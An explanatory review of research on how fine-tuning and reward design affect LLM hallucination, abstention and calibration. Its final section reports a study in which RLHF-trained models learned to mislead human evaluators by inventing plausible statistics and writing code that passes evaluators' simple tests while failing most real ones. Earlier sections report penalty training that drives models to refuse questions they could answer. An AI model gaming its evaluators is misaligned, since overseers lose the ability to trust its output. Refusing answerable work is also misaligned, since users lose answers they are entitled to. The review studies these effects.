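Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. However, the saved copy also has to run during training. Freezing protected the old facts because the model learned hardly any new ones, so it suits developers who only want to teach a format or style. In the larger models tested, updating all the attention layers' parameters was not restrictive enough, and the researchers had to limit training to one part of each layer. Penalising changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well, leaving accuracy at 83% or lower.

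The effect was smaller on ordinary instructions. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of requests and answers, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the highest value in any run, but only 2.6 points below its starting value. Accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting value with self-distillation and 4.3 points above it with attention-only training. In comparisons scored by another model, answers were rated better than reference answers 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. Small differences are unreliable because the factual test had only 229 questions and preference scores varied by a point or two between runs.

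Replaying old facts is another option. Zucchet and colleagues found that mixing them into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Dang and colleagues got better results by putting the known facts at the end. This helped even when known facts made up only the last 5% of the examples. At 20%, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than when the same examples were shuffled together.

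A developer can also undo part of the fine-tuning. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) restored the original values of the parameters that had changed most. They could reverse up to 90% of the changes without reducing accuracy, and in some cases accuracy improved by more than 10%.

### Rewriting the examples

The alternative is to change the data. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers the model did not know with "I don't know", which made its remaining answers more reliable but meant it answered fewer questions.

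*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 3,468 real requests and replies written by volunteers. The researchers split each reply into separate claims and had a language model write five questions about each factual claim. The base model of Qwen 3 4B then answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions produced a correct answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The first model then removed the claims that failed, or replaced the whole reply with a refusal if too little remained.

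They fine-tuned the base model on different versions of the replies and asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. The number of unsupported claims can be calculated from the other figures.

| Training replies | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
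| Claims that failed the recall test removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

The recall test removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also removed half of the supported ones, and the model refused half of the requests. An earlier method, which removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability, cut unsupported claims by about a third with almost no downside. In a second evaluation with less obscure subjects, the recall test led the model to refuse only 55 of 500 requests.

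Becker and colleagues also tried an existing method that replaces human replies with the base model's own. These replies should fit what the model knows, but they can contain its mistakes, and only 34.0% of the trained model's claims were supported. The share rose to 42.3% when the researchers checked the replies against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims for training, so matching the model's knowledge was not enough on its own. More data alone did not help much either, as a model trained on Tülu 3, a much larger set of examples, reached only 34.4%.

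### One data set and two models

As a hypothetical example, suppose a data set has 1,000 accurate facts, of which one model knows 95% and another knows 50%. Suppose also that fine-tuning raises both models' accuracy by 5 points by teaching them the answer format. The unknown facts lower accuracy in proportion to their share of the data, by 15 points when they make up half of it, roughly as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

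The model that knows 95% of the facts loses 1.5 points from training on the unknown ones but still gains 3.5 points overall, while the model that knows 50% loses 15 points from them and ends 10 points worse off. A fact-checker or an expert would give the data the same score in both cases, as would any data-quality measure that ignores the model. A developer therefore has to test what each model knows before choosing its fine-tuning examples.

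However, a developer shouldn't keep only the facts that the model knows best. Ye and colleagues sorted questions about places by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, then fine-tuned on 1,920 examples from one group at a time. The table gives the average accuracy of two Llama 3 models on new questions about the training topics and about other topics.

| How often the base model was right about the training facts | 8B, same topics | 70B, same topics | 8B, other topics | 70B, other topics |
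|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 52.9% |
| Up to 25% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 55.4% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 57.7% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 51.0% | 55.8% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% | 51.8% | 50.3% | 53.3% |

Training on partly known facts gave the best results in every column. Training on the best-known facts did little to improve accuracy on facts the model could only sometimes recall. Kaplan and colleagues found that it could even lower accuracy on weakly known facts, from about 15% to 5%.

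More examples of the same kind didn't help either. The models in Ye and colleagues' study did best with 240 examples, and the 8B model scored almost 9 points lower when fine-tuned on 1,920 unknown facts than on 240.

### The effect at different model sizes

Ye and colleagues tested five Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They sorted the training facts by what each model already knew, which kept the match between facts and model roughly constant as size changed. On the same topics, the gap in score between training on unknown facts and training on partly known ones was 12 points for the 8B model and 14 for the 70B model. On other topics, it was 7 and 5 points. The two models' scores can't be compared directly, because the researchers also sorted the test questions by what each model knew.

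Dang and colleagues repeated their main test on four models. Training on one type of unknown fact reduced accuracy on known facts of that type by about half in models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, by 81% in one with 8 billion and by 74% in one with 32 billion. They trained the two largest models for less time and with smaller updates, so the larger drops may not be due to size. Kaplan and colleagues found a somewhat smaller loss in larger models. Compared with training on known facts alone, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points in their models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters and by about 18 points in their 1.5-billion-parameter model.

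Larger models therefore did not consistently hallucinate less when they were fine-tuned on facts they did not know. But a larger model usually knows more before fine-tuning, so fewer facts in a given data set will be new to it. It is hard to rank size against data quality here because changing a model's size also changes how well the same data match what the model knows. None of these experiments varied the number of human raters.

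## Rewarding final answers and checking reasoning steps

Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions. A program, rather than a reward model, scores each response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This needs no human raters, but a correct answer earns the same score whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound.

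### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with p = 1/365, is therefore better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proved that this holds under such scoring whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

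Most tests developers use to compare models create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its ten-point scale rates an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

The usual correction, which goes back at least to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), so the expected score for answering is

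p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Awarding t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

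A model can follow such a rule only if it is given the penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question. To show how much the stated rule matters, they ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice. With the ordinary questions, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. The model was the same both times, so the instruction alone raised wrong answers by about 56 percentage points and correct answers by about 6.

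They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions and correct answers from 49% to 42%. That would be a decline in a ranking by accuracy. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models showed the same pattern. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

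### Refusing problems that have no answer

Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompts and the scoring. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of final-answer rewards during training. They trained four models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them problems that had no answer.

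OpenAI's o3-mini made many of these test problems by altering ordinary ones. In one, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers begin with 1, which determines which number was erased. The altered version leaves this out, so many answers are possible. After ordinary training, a model assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

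Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The refusal rate still fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and awarded 1 point for each refusal to answer one. The table shows how often the trained models refused unanswerable questions.

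| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

In the three larger models, this raised refusal rates above their level before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 85% of the word problems, compared with 30% before training. The smallest model hardly improved and needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to reach a refusal rate of about 90%. It was also the only model specialised in mathematics, so its size may not be the reason.

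Accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems usually fell by 5 points or less, but three of the models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The scoring rule may explain these larger losses. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable and has a 50% chance of solving an answerable one. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for answering and 0.1 for refusing, so answering is better. If its chance of solving a problem is only 5%, the average reward for answering drops to 0.045, and refusing is better. Training with this reward may therefore lead a model to refuse very hard problems as well as impossible ones.

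The results for factual questions are less informative than they look because the test contains only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that refused every factual question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues checked answerable questions only in mathematics. Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample of the training problems that o3-mini had altered, and judged about 13% of the alterations unsuccessful.

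### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, each with one ordinary model and one reasoning model. They used TruthfulQA, a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and HaluEval, in which the model has to pick the correct one of two answers. The reasoning model hallucinated more in every pair. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 45.2% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

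Li and Ng attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but four of the six reasoning models were trained without it. Their developers distilled them from DeepSeek-R1, which means they fine-tuned smaller models on its written reasoning. Li and Ng compared these models with ordinary versions that had been through general instruction training. At least two of the distilled models started from base models without that training, so its absence could explain part of the gap.

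Some of the scores are also too low to be explained by factual errors alone. A model that chose at random on HaluEval would be right about half the time, yet the distilled version of Qwen 7B scored 11.6%. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, for instance because it reached the length limit before it finished reasoning.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups reasoning models by training method. Some developers use a full pipeline, fine-tuning the model on worked reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. Others use only distillation or only reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, with the ordinary model's score before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it.

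| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Full pipeline | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
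| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |

All four models with a full pipeline improved on both tests. The average score fell for all five distilled models and all three models trained only with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 in Li and Ng's tests but gave more correct answers in Yao and colleagues' tests. Both results can be right, because Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, which does not separate false answers from abstentions. If V3 abstained on 10% of the SimpleQA questions and R1 on none, R1 would give more false answers than V3 (71.5% against 66.2%) as well as more correct ones. The real abstention rates may differ, but Shi and colleagues' experiment makes a drop in abstentions plausible.

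Accuracy also counts a failure to answer as an error, though such a response may be useless without stating anything false. Yao and colleagues found that some models repeated the same flawed line of thought, sometimes without reaching an answer. Such repetition occurred in 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA responses from a model trained only with reinforcement learning, compared with 5.6% for one trained with a full pipeline.

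A tentative explanation fits most of these results. Written reasoning can help a model recall facts, and fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning seems to keep the reasoning from going in circles. But final-answer rewards remove any reason to abstain. In distillation, the larger model's reasoning may also rely on facts that the smaller one never learned, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can cause hallucination.

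Comparing released models cannot confirm this explanation, because the models with full pipelines also differ from the others in size, developer and training data. One of the four comparisons involves no difference in training, since Yao and colleagues ran the same model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on and off. They acknowledge that a proper test would require training models under stricter controls.

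They also report that incomplete pipelines erase information about uncertainty from a model's internal state. To test this, they trained a small classifier to predict from that state whether the model would answer correctly. However, nine of the ten accuracy figures they give for the classifier exactly match the models' TriviaQA scores, so those nine are not independent evidence.

Surveys of this research differ too. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describe the effect of full pipelines as disputed. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite both studies as consistently finding higher hallucination rates, omitting the improvement Yao and colleagues found with full pipelines.

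### Scoring each sentence

Li and Ng also developed a training method that scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. They call it factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization, or FSPO. For each factual training question, they had a passage from Wikipedia containing the relevant evidence. An automated checker compared every sentence of the model's reasoning with the passage and gave it one of three scores:

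- +1 if the passage supports the sentence
- 0 if the passage neither supports nor contradicts it, as with "Wait, let me check"
- −1 if the passage contradicts it

The total reward for a response is its final-answer score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not, plus the average of its sentence scores. The model writes eight responses to each question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. GRPO, the ordinary form of this training, applies the advantage equally to every token in the response. A positive advantage therefore makes all of those tokens more probable, including those in any false sentence.

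FSPO changes the sign of the advantage for some sentences. Suppose a response has the right final answer and four sentences with scores of +1, +1, 0 and −1. Its reward is 1 for the answer plus 0.25 for the mean sentence score, or 1.25. If the eight rewards average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its advantage is +1. The first three sentences keep that value, but the fourth, which was contradicted, gets −1, so training makes its tokens less probable even though the final answer is correct.

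A response with the same sentence scores but the wrong final answer has a reward of 0.25 and an advantage of −1. FSPO changes the advantage to +1 for the two supported sentences and leaves it at −1 for the other two. The model therefore learns to keep true statements even when the final answer is wrong.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they rewarded only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct or truthful answers for two of the models before and after training.

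| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 | 58.4 | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| HaluEval | 48.0 | 83.0 | 36.7 | 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 | 52.0 | 12.2 | 42.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 65.2 | 89.5 | 77.5 | 86.2 |

These gains reflect everything the models learned in training, including how to present an answer. To isolate the effect of the sentence scores, Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions with rewards only for final answers. FSPO did better throughout training on HaluEval and on a mathematics test. It also beat a version that added the average sentence score to the reward but applied the same advantage to every token. So directing the reward at particular sentences helped more than just including their scores in the total. Li and Ng published these comparisons only for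 this model, and as curves without exact values.

This experiment is some of the most direct evidence that the reasoning signal matters, because model size and training questions stayed the same and no human raters took part. But the checker tested whether each sentence was true according to the passage, not whether it followed from the sentences before it, so a true but irrelevant sentence earned +1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for rewarding accurate statements within the reasoning than for rewarding sound inference. FSPO also used information from the Wikipedia passages that the final-answer reward did not use.

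HaluEval scores improved as the number of factual questions rose to 2,000, but were worse with 4,000 and 8,000.

### Problems with the theoretical argument

Li and Ng support their method with three theorems about why final-answer rewards cause hallucination, but these are less convincing than the experiments.

One of them concerns noise in training. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of its updates is proportional to p(1 − p). This is about 0.01 for p = 0.01 and 0.25 for p = 0.5, so the variance is low when p is small, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high. The noise does become large relative to the average update. The variance divided by the square of the average is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 for p = 0.01 and 1 for p = 0.5. Noisy updates can make learning slow and unstable, but they don't push a model towards falsehoods in particular.

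Another theorem states that the model has to keep its outputs varied to find correct answers, and that this variety increases the risk of hallucination. The proof assumes that the model keeps exploring rather than showing that training makes it do so. But Hu and colleagues' survey reports that reinforcement learning usually makes outputs less varied.

The remaining theorem is sound but limited. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives a reward of 0 every time, so training has nothing to reinforce. This explains why a confident error can survive training, but not why errors would become more common. Li and Ng argue that FSPO solves the problem because a sentence that the passage supports or contradicts always provides a signal. By their own formula, however, every advantage is zero when all eight responses earn the same reward, and changing the sign of zero provides no signal.

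The theorems also don't cover abstention. Kalai and colleagues explain the loss of refusals better with a simpler argument, that a guess can be rewarded but admitting ignorance cannot.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of checking each step, a developer can reward a model for stating accurately how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to write an answer, an analysis of their uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

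correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.81, while one with a confidence of 0.1 scores only −0.01. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved that both incentives hold for a class of scoring rules, but not every rule works. With a logarithmic penalty for poor confidence estimates, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 30%, would earn about −0.31 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

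They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They also ran each trained model with and without the written analysis to find out whether any improvement came from the analysis or from the reward.

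| Reward in training | Writes analysis when tested | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and confidence | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and confidence | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward made much more difference than the written analysis, and accuracy hardly changed. Calibration error on the other tests was 0.40 before training, so rewarding correctness alone made it worse. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to written analysis, because the models rewarded only for correctness had not practised writing it in training.

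In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had analysed the uncertainty of a solution. After reinforcement learning, the calibration error on other subjects was 0.18, compared with 0.25 without the examples. But accuracy on those subjects was also lower, at 43.8% compared with 50.9%, possibly because fine-tuning had made the model forget some of what it knew. The researchers did not train a version on the same solutions and confidence values without the analyses, so it is unclear whether the analyses helped or only the additional examples did.

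A model can become better calibrated without hallucinating less. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly, with a stated confidence of 0%, has no calibration error. Stated confidence reduces false answers only if the user or the surrounding software discards answers whose confidence falls below some threshold. Even then, an average gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests means the threshold will often be wrong.

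### Penalties that teach a model to refuse everything

The more obvious method is to use the penalty rule itself as the training reward. Several groups have tried a version that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) credits this type of reward, as used in TruthRL, with reducing hallucination by 19.1%. *KARL* (2026) argues that rewards based only on confidence often leave hallucination rates high because they give the model no explicit way to abstain.

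Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, with larger penalties or harder questions, the rule can lead a model to refuse everything, including questions it could answer. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. Each update to the model's tendency to answer includes the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 for a = 0.001. As refusals become almost certain, the reward therefore has almost no effect on that tendency.

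Developers usually add a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues proved that the usual form of this force contains the same factor as the first, so both fade together and the second does not prevent the collapse. The problem arises when answering every training question would lose points on average and the model does not separate easy questions from hard ones well enough. Penalties on the hard questions then also suppress answers to the easy ones. As this happens, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model seems to be improving in the training record.

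The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with short factual questions. For 500 questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which confirms that the hard questions caused the collapse. All three training runs gave the same result. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before the model began to answer again.

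The training method can also change the effect of the penalty for wrong answers. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When only one response in a group attempts an answer and the rest refuse, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but in this situation it learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

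Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer and a confidence estimate during training and applying the threshold only when people use the model. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same questions. Its confidence then passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They measured confidence from the model's internal state rather than from a number it wrote, so the result does not directly confirm Damani and colleagues' method.

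Their analysis also shows that the average reward in that method, p², is almost flat near zero, so a model that improves from 0% to 10% on a hard question gains only 0.01 in reward. Giving correctness more weight than the confidence term fixes this, and Che and colleagues gave it twice as much.

These results are consistent with the successes with smaller penalties. TruthRL and *TIAR* both used a penalty of 1, and their training questions may have been easy enough that a model could answer all of them without losing points overall. Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they tested only one family of models.

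Model size may affect how well rewards for abstaining work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This may be because larger models are better at identifying which questions they can answer, and so lose fewer correct answers when they learn to abstain.

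The training experiments by Shi et al., Li and Ng, Damani et al., and Che et al. used rewards supplied by a program or another model. These experiments show that changing the reward can change hallucination and calibration while model size stays fixed. They provide no evidence about the number of human raters, and none of them measured bias-mirroring.

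## What human raters miss

A program can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer, but not a summary, a product description or most medical advice. To judge these, developers rely on people, often through a reward model trained on human ratings. Hiring more raters can reduce false answers only if the raters notice them.

### Fewer evasive answers and more wrong ones

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family and twelve to BigScience's BLOOM family. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as shortening a conference schedule, each in 15 wordings. A program sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant means that the model refused,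 hedged or didn't respond to the question.

Some of the models were base models, and developers had adapted the others with fine-tuning, human feedback or both. The adapted models answered more questions correctly, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The conditional hallucination rate was also higher in models trained with more computation.

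Part of this shift from avoidance to wrong answers is less alarming than it sounds, because base models often avoided a question by accident. They wrote text that nobody could read as an answer, much as the smallest GPT-3 did on TruthfulQA. Replacing that text with a wrong answer makes a model more misleading, but it doesn't mean that the model could previously detect which questions it would get wrong. Avoidance also did not rise consistently with question difficulty, as it would have if the models had abstained where they were most likely to be wrong.

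Nine of the adapted models have a base counterpart with the same size and pretraining text, so comparing the pairs isolates the effect of adaptation. Only three pairs involve human preference ratings: the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and their chat versions, which went through RLHF along with other training. The other six are BLOOM models and their BLOOMz versions, which BigScience fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks without RLHF. Zhou and colleagues observed the shift from avoidance to error in the BLOOM family too, so human rating can't be its only cause. They didn't vary or record the number of raters behind any model, so their results can't show whether more raters would have helped.

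To test whether people notice the errors, the study asked participants, mostly non-experts recruited online, to label model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to choose "unsure". They rarely mistook a wrong answer for a right one on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are both simple to verify. In the other three areas, such mistakes were not rare at any level of difficulty. People recognised that some questions were hard but did not become correspondingly more suspicious of the answers.

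### Abstention in newer models

GPT-4 almost never abstained, but that is no longer typical. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions. The first offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering", and the second replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one.

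When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. The three Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions and the two Gemini models on about 6%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra had the largest rise, 11.1 points, but it still chose an option about 26% of the time when all of them were wrong.

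Missing knowledge explains the small average rise in abstention in some cases. A model that never learned a particular Arctic finding can't tell whether the right answer is on the list, so it has the same reason to abstain from both versions of the question. But missing knowledge doesn't justify almost never abstaining from either version.

Models with similar knowledge can hallucinate at very different rates depending on how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Developers can evidently train models to abstain, but it is unclear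 from these tests how much human ratings contributed.

### Assertive wording hides factual errors

Ratings from ordinary crowdworkers can discourage models from declining to answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected ratings of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. A reward model trained on such scores would rate a wrong answer above a refusal.

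*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from Wu and Aji, whose raters preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how well people detect errors. They gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language, or gave no instruction about style. Crowdworkers checked the 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

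| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts, about a fifth of that rate in texts with no style instruction and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The cautious texts contained fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers ranked the three styles in reverse order, finding the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which had the most.

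The researchers' sample had only about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts and could easily be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much larger, and a few careless workers could not easily explain it, because each crowd label combined about four people's judgements. The instructions also asked the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

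Raters also seem to judge factual accuracy partly from their general impression of a text. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response to a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but did not change whether its statements were true, yet the crowdworkers marked it as less factual.

More assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality level. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways.

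### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of RLHF by comparing each model before and after it on one of two tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

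The researchers used two reward models for reading. One learned from 8,525 ratings that evaluators with no time limit gave to the same type of answers and arguments. The other learned from 38,716 general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated one. Because their pilot study had found that people usually tried a couple of simple tests, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

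After training, 35 evaluators with experience in reading tasks had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | False positives, before | False positives, after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
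|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Human approval rose by 6.0 points in the first row, 9.4 in the second and 14.3 in the third, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

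The trained reading model became better at inventing plausible statistics and at arguing consistently for one answer. The untrained model often contradicted itself, which revealed its mistakes. The trained coding model wrote less readable programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Most evaluators made the same kind of mistake. Error rates rose for 71% of them in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third. The readers used their full three minutes and the programmers wrote slightly more tests than before, so they were not trying less hard.

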